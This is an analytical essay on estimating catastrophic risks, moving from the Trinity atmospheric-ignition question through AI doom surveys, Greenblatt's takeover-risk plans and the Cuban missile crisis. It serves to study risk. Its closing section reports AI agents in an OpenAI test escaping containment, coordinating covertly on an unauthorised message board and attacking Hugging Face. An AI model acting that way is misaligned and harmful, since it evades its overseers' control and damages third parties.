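Early in the American project to build an atomic bomb, the physicist Edward Teller worried that the explosion might set the atmosphere on fire. Air is mostly nitrogen, and he thought that two nitrogen nuclei might fuse if they were hot enough, and release enough energy to make their neighbours fuse too. Robert Oppenheimer went to Michigan to discuss the problem with Arthur Compton, a senior leader of the project. Teller recalled in an interview for Web of Stories that Compton treated the danger as one of the main arguments for a separate laboratory. Hans Bethe, another physicist in the group, said in a 1982 interview quoted by Nautilus that he "didn't believe it from the first minute" and had found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculations.

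Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin then studied the question in more detail. A fusion fire can spread only if the burning air produces energy faster than it loses it. Hot electrons give off X-rays, which carry energy away because the atmosphere is transparent to them. According to Physics Today, the three physicists divided the rate of loss by the rate of production and called the result the "safety factor". If the factor is above 1, the fire dies out. It fell as the temperature rose, but loss always exceeded production. Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes a passage of their report in which they add that only bombs much larger than those under consideration could reach the necessary temperatures, and that a further kind of energy loss would stop the reaction even then. The report is dated August 1946, a year after the Trinity test of the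 first bomb. In it, the physicists still called further work highly desirable, because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

A safety factor measures the margin if the physics is right. It is not a probability, and it does not include the chance that the physics is wrong.

The famous "three in a million" comes from the novelist Pearl Buck's 1959 account of an interview with Compton. As Discover quotes her, Compton said he would not have proceeded if the chance of vaporising the earth had been more than about three in a million. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives the figure from the same interview as one in three million, which is nine times smaller, but the text Discover quotes supports the larger number. When the physicist H. C. Dudley revived the story in 1975, Bethe replied that Buck had "completely misunderstood"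 Compton and that there had been "no chance whatever" of igniting the atmosphere.

The figure rests on one writer's report of a conversation, fourteen years after the test, and a physicist who knew the calculations rejected it. Compton may well have named such a limit, but the most risk he would accept is little evidence of how large the risk was. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone corresponds to an average loss of roughly 7,000 lives, not counting anyone born later.

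### When the safety argument may be wrong

Bethe's "no chance whatever" is only as reliable as the argument behind it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert who calculates the probability of a disaster is really giving its probability *if the argument is watertight*. The underlying theory may be wrong, the model may leave something out, or somebody may have made a mistake in the arithmetic. If *X* is the disaster and *A* means that the argument is sound, the total probability is

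P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

The first product is the risk if the argument is sound, times the chance that it is sound. The second is the risk if the argument is flawed, times the chance that it is flawed.

Suppose physicists calculate a risk of one in a billion, and one such argument in a thousand contains a serious error. The total also depends on how dangerous the experiment would be if this argument were one of the bad ones:

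| Risk if the argument is flawed | Total risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | about 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

In the second row, the total is a thousand times the calculated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error, so a lower calculated figure would barely change the total. *Probing the Improbable* uses the Large Hadron Collider as its test case, and *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist put the probability of a black-hole disaster at the collider below 10⁻⁴⁰. Replacing one in a billion with 10⁻⁴⁰ lowers the total in the second row only from 1.001 in a million to 1.000 in a million.

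A second argument that relies on different physics would help much more. If each argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the errors are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. The total then drops to about two in a billion. Two papers that use the same theory would be much less reassuring, since one mistake could invalidate both.

The method's weak point is the left-hand column of the table, which gives the chance of disaster if the argument for safety fails. Someone has to estimate that chance by judgment, because the failed argument can no longer be used to calculate it. It need not be high, since a bad argument for safety can still have a true conclusion. The last two rows show that if the disaster would be very unlikely even without the argument, doubts about the argument don't matter much.

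The same formula applies to arguments for danger. Suppose someone argues that superintelligence has a 95% chance of killing everyone. A listener who gives the argument a 40% chance of being sound, and would otherwise put the risk at 5%, should estimate it at 41%.

### What people say about AI

In December 2024 the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers how likely it was that further progress in AI would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The wording is the same as in its 2023 survey, quoted in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The question has no deadline. AI Impacts published the results in September 2026, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives a median of 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and a mean of 18.3%. Answers varied widely, with a quarter of the researchers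 saying 1% or less and a quarter saying 25% or more, according to Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and score predictions, asks a narrower question. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* counts an AI-related event as a catastrophe only if more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek report of a Bloomberg article, gives the answers from a round in late spring 2026. AI experts gave a median chance of 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. Superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting other events, gave medians of 0.1%, 0.88% and 2.4% for the same years.

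The institute has since started the *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), in which several AI systems search for evidence and submit new forecasts every week. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) reports that these systems put the chance of AI killing about a billion people below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050.

The best-known figure from the head of an AI company is 25%, from Dario Amodei of Anthropic. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) describes this as his estimate of the chance of human extinction within the next few decades. But the September 2025 Axios story it links to calls the 25% his "p(doom)", a slang term for the probability of disaster that has no fixed deadline or definition. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he thought there was a more than 10% chance of AI killing all humans "within the next decade".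 Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* notes that this was a personal view and that he considered the risk from current models low.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses a much lower threshold for catastrophe, at more than a million deaths or more than 100 billion dollars in losses. In late 2025, its 272 experts rated 24 risks over the years to 2030. They judged that 18 of these each had a more than 10% chance of reaching that threshold under business as usual.

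| Who | What counts | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2024 | Extinction or similarly permanent, severe disempowerment | None stated | Median 10%, mean 18% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | More than 10% of people die within five years | To 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 0.3% / 2% / 5% |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | Same | Same | 0.1% / 0.88% / 2.4% |
| AI forecasters, 2026 | About a billion deaths | To 2030 / 2050 | Under 0.5% / under 5% |
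| Amodei, 2025 | Extinction, in the institute's summary | "Next few decades" | 25% |
| Hubinger, 2026 | Death of all humans | Ten years | Over 10% |
| 272 experts, 2025 | A million deaths or $100 billion in losses | To 2030 | Over 10% for each of 18 risks |

### Why the numbers can't be lined up

These figures describe different events, and often neither event includes the other, so they don't show that Amodei is about twelve times as worried about 2050 as the expert panel. If AI systems took permanent control of the world and left nearly everyone alive, AI Impacts would count that and the forecasting panel would not. The panel, but not AI Impacts, would count an engineered plague that killed a billion people, even if civilisation later recovered.

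Estimates for different periods can't be converted into one another either, unless we know what kind of danger the forecaster had in mind. If Hubinger's 10% came from a constant state risk, it would grow to about 54% by 2100. If it all came from a single step during the next ten years, it would still be about 10% in 2100. The expert panel's medians rise by 0.06 to 0.09 percentage points a year throughout the century, which would fit a state risk, but also a single dangerous step if the panel had no idea when it would come.

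Deadlines also change as people repeat the numbers. The *Los Angeles Times* article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) correctly reports Hubinger's deadline as "within the next decade", but the summary at the top changes it to "this decade", which cuts the time by more than half.

Forecasters make different assumptions about what other people will do. One may give a low figure because she expects governments to restrict dangerous AI, and it would be a mistake to cite her figure as a reason against restrictions. Estimates also depend on how fast AI advances. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert put the chance of catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08% if progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. Any overall figure also combines the risk from careful developers with the risk from careless ones.

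Survey results also depend on who is asked and how. AI Impacts invited nearly 20,000 researchers and about 2,000 replied, and Portfolio reports that its researchers think people at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI association, declined to take part in an earlier round. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that many of the questions adopt the perspective of people who already fear extinction. In the 2023 round, the share of researchers who gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction ranged from 38% to 51%, depending on the wording. A self-selected audience at a Harvard event on AI risk gave a median answer of around 50% to a slightly altered version of the question.

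Asking AI systems does not avoid these problems. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 models, the kind of system behind chatbots, answered the AI Impacts question. Their answers centred on the median answer of the surveyed researchers, but this is weak confirmation because the models' training data probably included material about the surveys.

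How catastrophe is defined also matters for policy. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, many risk-management frameworks call a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years "intolerable". AI's risk is far over that limit if catastrophe means 100 billion dollars in losses. If it means the death of a tenth of humanity, the risk is far under the limit, provided the forecasting panel is right.

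### Are such numbers worth using at all?

*AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay its two writers reposted in 2026, accepts forecasting in general but argues that estimates of extinction from AI have no validated method behind them. If two people announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, nobody would act on it without asking for their evidence, and the essay holds AI estimates to the same standard. It also argues that governments have to justify burdensome restrictions to the public and shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

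The usual remedy for vague expert opinion is to define the event, set a deadline and check who was right. Harford observes that this falls short when the prediction is that everybody will die, since no one would be left to check it. Forecasters can build a track record on smaller disasters, such as an AI failure that kills a thousand people. That record would be useful evidence, but someone who predicts accidents well may still be badly wrong about whether a superintelligence could be controlled.

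*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues for using the numbers anyway. It notes that the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* had no large statistical trials to draw on either. Risk managers commonly have to work with imprecise and contested probabilities, and they cannot avoid this when "doing nothing" is itself one of the options.

This reply seems right but incomplete. A government that permits or bans a launch is acting as if the risk is below or above some level, even if nobody writes down a number. The useful question is therefore which choices would change if the true figure were much higher or lower, though a median of 10% is still not a measurement.

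### Choosing with a range of 2% to 50%

Suppose a decision-maker has read all this and can say only that launching superintelligence today would carry a risk of somewhere between 2% and 50%. As in the earlier timing examples, the launch risk falls by 10% a year, and she is counting the interests of people alive today, who die at a rate of 2.5% a year. At 2% she should launch at once, and at 50% she should wait about nine years. The table adds a compromise and gives the chance of getting through both the wait and the launch:

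| Plan | If today's risk is 2% | If it is 50% | Average | Largest shortfall from the best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 98% | 50% | 74% | 14 points |
| Wait 3 years | 91% | 58% | 75% | 7 points |
| Wait 9 years | 79% | 64% | 71% | 19 points |

If she gives both figures equal credence and averages them, the launch risk is 26% and the best of the three plans is to wait three years. Averaging is right for a one-off step if she maximises expected utility and doesn't expect to learn anything more, since only the overall probability affects the calculation. But she has no real basis for giving the figures equal credence. High figures also dominate an average. If she gave the 50% only a tenth of the weight, it would still account for 5 of the resulting 6.8 percentage points.

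Some forecasters instead combine opinions by multiplying the odds and taking the square root. Here the odds against catastrophe are 49:1 and 1:1, which combine to 7:1, or a risk of 12.5%. She should launch now if the risk is 12.5%, but wait if it is 26%, the simple average. The simple average is correct if she thinks one of the two figures is true but doesn't know which. The other method is meant to pool the judgments of people who each know something different, and it gives extreme opinions less influence.

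Acting on the worst credible value means assuming 50% and waiting nine years. This protects her best if the high figure is right, but loses her 19 points if the low one is. The advice is unstable because it depends entirely on who counts as credible. Adding one expert who says 90% would lengthen the wait by about six years, even if a hundred others said 2%. The dangers of waiting also have a worst credible value, so someone who uses the highest estimate for the launch but the middle estimate for war or disease has biased the comparison towards delay.

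The third approach is to look for a plan that does reasonably well whichever figure is right. Waiting three years never falls more than 7 points short of the best plan, though it isn't the best at either end of the range. The other two plans can fall short by 14 or 19 points. In this example, waiting three years also has the highest average, so the two approaches agree. Safety measures with small drawbacks also often do well across the range. One that removes a tenth of the launch risk is worth 0.2 percentage points at the low end and 5 at the high end, so if its drawbacks amount to less than 0.2 points, nobody whose estimate falls within the range has a reason to oppose it.

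Sometimes the disagreement doesn't affect today's choice. On the earlier assumptions, someone who counts only extinction should wait until the launch risk falls to 1%, which takes seven years if the risk starts at 2% and 39 years if it starts at 50%. The optimist and the pessimist can therefore agree not to launch this year, and their disagreement won't matter for seven years. The choice between launching now and never launching can also be the same across the range of risk estimates. On Bostrom's simplest assumptions, the break-even risk is 97%, so everyone in the range prefers launching. With his 3% discount rate, it is 44%, so those at the top of the range prefer never launching.

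A commenter on Hanania's article thinks that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for very similar policies. That is correct in these examples, where the best choice depends on whose interests count rather than on which of the two figures is right. Both figures are below 20%, so launching now is best for people alive today. Both are above 1%, so waiting is best for the species.

Finding out more is valuable when the number changes the choice. If the decision-maker could learn at once whether 2% or 50% was right, she could pick the best plan in each case, and her average chance would rise from 75% to 81%. Even waiting five years for a conclusive answer would be slightly better than choosing a launch date now.

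An answer that settles disagreement about the chance of catastrophe may not be available. In a Forecasting Research Institute study, 22 people with opposing views worked together to find questions that would settle their disagreement and that they could check by 2030. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics at 0.12%. Learning the answer to one of the best questions they found would close only about 5% of that gap on average.

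## Does the competence of those in charge change the odds?

Two experts who disagree about the risk from AI may agree about the technology and disagree about the people who will build it. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a careful team builds the first superintelligence, with a 10% risk of catastrophe, and a 60% chance that a careless team does, with a 50% risk. The overall risk is

0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 50% = 34%

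The 34% figure combines two estimates about the technology, one for each team, with a forecast of which team will act first, so it is not the risk for either team alone. If the careful team's chance of being first rose to 80%, the overall risk would drop to 18% without any technical progress.

Anyone who knows which team will act should use that team's own risk instead of the 34% average. People can easily count competence twice by adjusting the average, which already includes a 40% chance that the team in charge will be careful. The careful team's risk is 10%, but someone who cuts 34% by four fifths because the team is careful would understate it at about 7%. Multiplying 34% by five because careless teams are five times as dangerous overstates the risk, giving an impossible 170%.

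The survey figures in the previous section also combine careful and careless developers. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, states his conditions more clearly. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he thinks people are more likely than not to lose control of AI "under current race conditions". We can infer little from his estimate about what would happen under other conditions.

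Splitting the figure also shows where extra care would help most. The careless team accounts for 30 of the 34 points, so halving its risk would lower the total by 15 points, while halving the careful team's risk would lower it by only two. *Ten people on the inside*, an essay by a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, gives similar advice for cases where the leading developer is irresponsible. It suggests that responsible companies that are behind should perhaps prioritize safety research the leader could adopt over reducing the risks from their own systems.

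### The logistic success curve

In *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and very pessimistic writer on AI risk, uses an invented dialogue to argue that extra effort makes little difference when the people in charge are badly suited to the job. Mr Topaz runs a start-up that is building drones to buy and sell goods by themselves, and he sees no need to worry that somebody might trick them into handing out money. Amber, an investor, asks Coral, a security expert, to give him some tips. Amber says that even raising the chance of secure drones from 0% to 10% would be worth a lot.

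Coral replies that effort multiplies the odds rather than adding percentage points. If the odds against the company are 1,000,000:1, some tactful advice might improve them fivefold, to 200,000:1, but the chance of success would still round to 0.0%.

If the odds of success start at *o* and effort multiplies them by *k*, the new probability of success is

*k* × *o* / (1 + *k* × *o*)

A fivefold improvement therefore has very different effects on different projects:

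| Chance of success before | Odds before | Chance after | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1:999,999 | 5 in a million | 0.0004 |
| 1% | 1:99 | 4.8% | 3.8 |
| 10% | 1:9 | 36% | 26 |
| 50% | 1:1 | 83% | 33 |
| 90% | 9:1 | 98% | 8 |
| 99% | 99:1 | 99.8% | 0.8 |

The same improvement would help most for a project that starts with about a 31% chance of success, raising it to 69%. If each unit of effort multiplies the odds by the same amount, the chance of success plotted against effort is an S-shaped logistic curve, nearly flat at both ends and steep in the middle. Coral would look for ways to improve a project with a 15% chance, perhaps to 30% or 80%. Reaching 30% requires multiplying the odds by about 2.4, and reaching 80% requires multiplying them by about 23.

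Coral thinks the person in charge largely determines where a project starts on the curve. An outside adviser couldn't rescue the drone company, because she would need the authority to impose delays that Topaz would refuse. Replacing Topaz would also be hard, since investors who lack a talent for security can't easily recognise it in others. Coral also expects a secure version of a new product to take at least 50% or two years longer to build than an insecure one, whichever is less, so a boss who fears competitors will be tempted to skip the extra work.

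However, the curve doesn't imply that a project with a tiny chance of success is hopeless. Nine fivefold improvements in the odds, one after another, would raise a one-in-a-million chance to about 66%. Coral's pessimism also depends on her belief that Topaz would never accept that many improvements.

### Is the curve the right shape?

One argument for an S-shaped curve is that nobody knows exactly how much competence a difficult task requires. Suppose people's best guesses cluster around some level. A team far below that level will probably fail even if it improves a little, and a team far above it will probably succeed anyway. A small improvement matters most to a team near that level, because it could easily turn failure into success. This reasoning supports the general shape but not the exact formula. The chance of success at the lowest levels of competence depends on how confident people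 are about what the task requires.

When a plan needs many things to go right, a small increase in competence from a low level also barely improves the odds. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* counts eight conditions that Google's April 2025 safety plan depends on, and argues that the plan fails if any one fails. If the conditions were independent and each had a 50% chance of holding, the plan would have a 0.4% chance of success. Making one condition certain would raise that to only 0.8%. If each condition had a 90% chance of holding, the plan would have a 43% chance of success.

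The curve fits less well when a project has independent flaws that people can fix one at a time. Suppose a system has ten flaws, each with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, and each repair multiplies it by 1.25. The last column below shows a logistic curve on which the first repair has the same effect:

| Flaws repaired | Chance of success with independent flaws | On the logistic curve |
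|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 11% |
| 3 | 21% | 20% |
| 5 | 33% | 30% |
| 8 | 64% | 48% |
| 10 | 100% | 60% |

The two columns are close for a very flawed project and separate as the project improves. On the logistic curve, the gains start to shrink once the chance of success passes 50%. With independent flaws, each repair adds more than the one before, and the last adds 20 percentage points, so a team that has fixed most of the flaws has the strongest reason to fix the rest. With Zeckhauser's revolver, each bullet removed adds the same amount, one sixth, to the chance of survival.

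*The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 essay by the head of the French think tank CeSIA, quotes Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, as saying he once thought AI safety would take brilliant new insights. He now thinks that about 40 measures, none of which seems very hard, would probably remove much of the problem. But he has become much more pessimistic about how many of them AI companies have the time or willingness to carry out. *A playbook for AI risk reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* also describes separate ways to improve the odds: alignment research, standards and monitoring, careful AI projects, and information security.

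A list of 40 possible repairs is encouraging only if somebody makes them. A company that skips one safety measure because it is in a hurry will probably skip others for the same reason. The flaws may be technically independent but have the same cause in the company's management. If so, the project's prospects depend mostly on whether the management changes.

Backup safeguards raise a similar issue. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes catching and fixing misaligned systems even if nobody knows how to prevent misalignment. If four independent checks each caught 80% of misaligned systems, together they would miss only 0.16%. But if all four shared a blind spot covering 5% of misaligned systems, they would miss about 5%, more than 30 times as many.

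Readers of Yudkowsky's dialogue disputed whether every part of a system has to be secure. One pointed to Qubes, an operating system that isolates programs so that an attacker who breaks into one doesn't gain control of the rest. Another replied that Qubes works only because its designers made security a main goal from the start and accepted a slower, less convenient system. That reply supports Coral's view of leadership, but Qubes still shows that good design can reduce the number of things that have to go right.

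The reader who brought up Qubes also doubted that Coral could make a million predictions at million-to-one odds and be wrong only once. The previous section's formula for flawed arguments quantifies this objection. Suppose there is a 1% chance that Coral has misjudged the company, and that if she has, its chance of success is 20%. Its overall chance is then at least 0.2%, about 2,000 times her figure. Nearly all of that chance comes from the possibility that she is wrong, so advice could help in that case. If advice would then double the company's chance, it would raise the overall chance to about 0.4%, which might be worth an afternoon of her time.

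### What could political will achieve?

Whether more care would greatly reduce the risk from AI depends on where developers are on the curve. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, has estimated the risk of an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from people, at different levels of effort. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, describes five situations in order of decreasing political will:

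- **Plan A:** strong international cooperation allows about ten years of heavy investment in safety and a slow, controlled development of advanced AI.
- **Plan B:** the US government secures a lead of one to three years for safety work.
- **Plan C:** a leading company spends its lead of two to nine months on safety.
- **Plan D:** the company's leaders take little interest, and a small internal team does what it can with limited computing power.
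- **Plan E:** hardly anyone makes a dedicated effort.

His estimates of takeover risk run from 7% under Plan A to 75% under Plan E, with B, C and D in between. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* puts his figure for Plan D at about 45% and describes that plan as roughly today's world, with perhaps ten people in each company trying to implement safety measures.

These are one researcher's judgements, and he has already revised one of them. According to the same essay, he later put the risk of a takeover under Plan A at about 19%, in connection with the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. On his earlier figures, moving from Plan D to Plan A would have improved the odds of avoiding a takeover about elevenfold, from 1.2:1 to 13:1. With the revised figure for Plan A, the improvement is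 about three and a half times.

On either set of figures, AI development is on the steep part of the curve, where a given improvement in the odds changes the probability a lot. But someone who thinks present methods have a one-in-a-million chance of controlling a superintelligence would expect the same improvement to achieve almost nothing. So two people can agree about how much a given effort improves the odds and still disagree about whether it is worthwhile.

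AI companies seem able to improve considerably without inventing anything new. The CeSIA essay reports that the highest overall score in SaferAI's company ratings is 35%, for Anthropic, and that a company combining the best practices of all its competitors would score 59%. These scores aren't probabilities of success.

Any overall risk drawn from Greenblatt's figures also depends on a political forecast. Suppose someone considers only plans A, D and E, uses his original risk estimates, and gives the plans a 10%, 60% and 30% chance of being the one followed. Her overall risk is about 50%. If she became more hopeful about politics and changed those chances to 40%, 45% and 15%, it would fall to about 34%, even though her views on AI hadn't changed.

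The difference between two plans may also reflect more than the extra effort. Governments might agree to Plan A only after a frightening accident, which would be evidence that AI was harder to control than people had thought. If they agreed because AI was advancing slowly, some of the safety under Plan A would come from the slow progress. Greenblatt's estimates suggest that political will could matter a great deal, but they can't establish how much of the difference it would cause.

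### Rational leaders in a dangerous crisis

Rational leaders choose what best serves their aims, given what they believe. Competent leaders also have accurate beliefs and can get an organisation to carry out their decisions. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 suggests that a situation can be dangerous even when the leaders on both sides are rational.

The Cuban missile crisis began when American surveillance photographs showed that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy ordered a naval blockade, then made a partly secret deal with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to remove the Soviet missiles from Cuba and American missiles from Italy and Turkey. Kennedy's adviser Theodore Sorensen wrote in his 1965 biography that the president later put the odds of the Soviets going to war at between one in three and even. The Harvard Gazette's *JFK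 and the Cuban missile crisis* (2007) attributes the same range to historians looking back, along with an estimate of 100 million deaths. The range is a degree of belief about a single event, and its appearance in both sources is weak evidence that anyone calculated it independently.

Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, said in the documentary *The Fog of War* (2003) that Kennedy, Khrushchev and the Cuban leader Fidel Castro were all rational but still came very close to destroying their societies. He thought luck had prevented a war. The journalist Michael Dobbs argues in Connecticut Public's *On The Brink* (2008) that Kennedy and Khrushchev were practically on the same side by the end, because both were looking for a way out.

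If Dobbs is right, much of the remaining danger came from things neither leader fully controlled. Suppose each of the 13 days of the crisis had carried a 2% chance that an accident or unauthorised attack would start a war. The total risk would have been about 23%, even if both leaders had wanted peace throughout.

The leaders also had false or incomplete beliefs. Most of Kennedy's advisers wanted him to bomb the missile sites and then invade. TIME describes General Curtis LeMay, the head of the air force, assuring him that the Soviets would not respond to an attack and warning that a blockade would lead to war. According to the Harvard Gazette, later meetings between veterans of the crisis revealed that the Soviets had nine short-range nuclear missiles in Cuba for use against an invasion, and that local commanders could fire them without further orders, though some historians dispute that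 the commanders had this authority. An adviser could have reasoned well from what he knew and still recommended an invasion that started a nuclear war.

Another president might have followed that advice, so an estimate of the risk in 1962 must take into account who was in office. Even a known leader's behavior in a crisis is hard to predict. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, wrote that the pressure brought out unexpected strengths in some people and was too much for others.

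Historians still disagree about whether luck or skill ended the Cuban missile crisis peacefully. Sorensen credited Kennedy's skill, but the peaceful ending is only weak evidence for that. If a skilled president would have avoided war 90% of the time and an unskilled one 50% of the time, the peaceful ending should raise someone's confidence that Kennedy was skilled from 50% to only 64%. Records of what he knew and how he decided are better evidence of his skill than the outcome.

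People also disagree about which decisions to judge. The chapter *The Cuban Missile Crisis* argues that it was irresponsible and unnecessary for Kennedy to go to the brink of nuclear war. Sorensen said that removing the missiles from Turkey might have made America's allies doubt its promise to defend them. Even if Kennedy handled the crisis brilliantly once it had started, that doesn't show he was right to run the risk.

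### Can an organisation be reliable enough?

Leaders depend on large organisations, which can fail even when everyone in them is doing a good job. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will have serious accidents however well people run them. The parts of these systems interact in ways that operators can't foresee or quickly understand, which he called interactive complexity. The systems are also tightly coupled, so one failure leads rapidly to the next and leaves little time to step in. His main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where several small faults combined and misleading instruments led the operators to make things worse.

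Perrow thought that no form of management could deal with both unexpected interactions and tight coupling. Operators facing unexpected interactions need the freedom to improvise, but tight coupling calls for strict central control, because there is no time for discussion and one person's improvisation may endanger everyone. Extra safety devices can add more interactions. He concluded that societies should give up nuclear weapons and nuclear power and manage less dangerous technologies more carefully.

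Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers at Berkeley took a more hopeful view after studying organisations that seemed to run dangerous systems with remarkably few serious accidents, including air traffic control and American aircraft carriers. They found leaders who put safety first, spare equipment and overlapping duties, constant training, and a culture of reporting mistakes. On a carrier, authority could pass from senior officers to whoever understood the immediate danger, and even a junior sailor could stop a landing. The carriers therefore combined central discipline with local freedom, which Perrow had thought very difficult.

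The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. He found many more near-misses than the safety record suggested. The case had looked favourable to the high-reliability researchers, because the armed forces had plenty of money and strict discipline, and no accidental nuclear war had happened.

During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm that also alerted other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, and pilots prepared to take off in fighters armed with nuclear weapons. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway and flashing his lights.

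Alarms of this kind illustrate Sagan's point that backup systems can create danger as well as reduce it. Suppose one sensor misses 10% of real attacks and has a 1% chance of a false alarm each year. Adding a second, independent sensor and responding if either goes off cuts the missed attacks to 1% but raises the yearly chance of a false alarm to about 2%. Whether the second sensor makes people safer depends on which error is more likely to lead to war.

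Sagan also found that military organisations often failed to learn from near-misses, because officers had reasons to protect their careers and units. He concluded that Perrow's theory explained the evidence better. Defenders of the high-reliability view can reply that somebody stopped each of these incidents before it became a nuclear war, as at Volk Field. Near-misses are hard to use as a test of the two theories, because one side can count them as failures and the other as successful recoveries.

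The lack of an accidental nuclear war doesn't settle the matter either. The probability of getting through the 45 years of the Cold War without one would be about 96% if the yearly risk were 0.1%, and about 64% if it were 1%. That outcome is therefore only one and a half times as likely under the lower risk.

Under both theories, competent management can make accidents rarer, even if it can't eliminate them. An organisation can also learn from small accidents as long as it survives them. Perrow's argument matters most when the first serious accident could also be the last. A carrier crew becomes reliable by landing aircraft thousands of times, but nobody can practise launching the first superintelligence that way.

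### Should people plan around their own failings?

A decision-maker may know that she could handle a danger safely but expect that she won't. The philosophers Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter discussed this problem in *Oughts, Options, and Actualism* (1986), with the example of Professor Procrastinate. An editor invites him to review a book, and he is the best person for the job. He could accept and write the review. But if he accepted, he would keep putting it off and never finish. If he declines, someone less qualified will write an adequate review.

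Jackson and Pargetter think he should decline. Their view is called actualism, because it judges an option by what would actually happen if the person took it. Possibilists reply that he should accept, because accepting is part of the best course of action open to him. Only his own future choices could prevent him from writing the review.

Suppose a review by Procrastinate is worth 100, one by the other reviewer is worth 60, and having no review is worth 0. If there is a 10% chance that Procrastinate would write the review, accepting has an expected value of 10, much less than the 60 from declining. He should accept only if the chance is above 60%.

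Possibilists object that under actualism, people can use their own vices as excuses. Suppose a man could easily murder nobody, but would murder two people if he didn't murder one. Actualism seems to imply that he ought to commit the single murder. Jackson and Pargetter can answer that he ought to murder nobody, just as Procrastinate ought to accept *and* write the review. They deny only that Procrastinate ought to accept, given that he would not then write it. This answer implies that a person can be obliged to do two things together without being obliged to do the first, which many philosophers find hard to believe.

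The two sides disagree about less than it seems. If Procrastinate could make himself finish, perhaps by promising to pay a colleague a large sum if he missed the deadline, both sides could recommend that he make that promise and accept. They could also agree that he deserves blame if he declines out of laziness. The editor doesn't control what Procrastinate does later, so she should choose a reviewer based on what Procrastinate is likely to do.

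An AI developer can be in the same position as Procrastinate. Suppose building a dangerous system now carries a 10% risk of catastrophe if the developer then pauses for safety work, and a 50% risk if it doesn't. A slower plan carries a 20% risk and doesn't rely on a pause. If there is only a 40% chance that the developer would pause, building now carries a 34% risk, the same as in the example of the two teams. The slower plan is safer if the chance of a pause is below 75%. A possibilist could insist that the developer ought to build now and pause, but the possibility of a 10% risk gives other people no reason to accept a 34% risk.

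A similar question divides people who work on AI policy. Greenblatt recommends concentrating mainly on Plans C and D, although he thinks Plan A would be much safer. The CeSIA essay criticizes his framework for treating political will as fixed, when advocates could try to increase it. The AI Futures Project describes its version of Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction. These positions are compatible if some people prepare for the conduct they expect while others try to change it. Counting on Plan A before anyone has secured it would be a mistake.

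### What the incidents of 2026 show

AI developers now have their own record of accidents. In the most serious one covered here, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt worked with them under contract.

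This is direct evidence about competence, because OpenAI's barriers failed to contain the agents and its monitoring didn't end the attack on the first day. The message board also resembles Perrow's interactive complexity, since it let the agents work together in a way the test's designers hadn't intended. However, one agent refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious, as a comment on the forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* points out.

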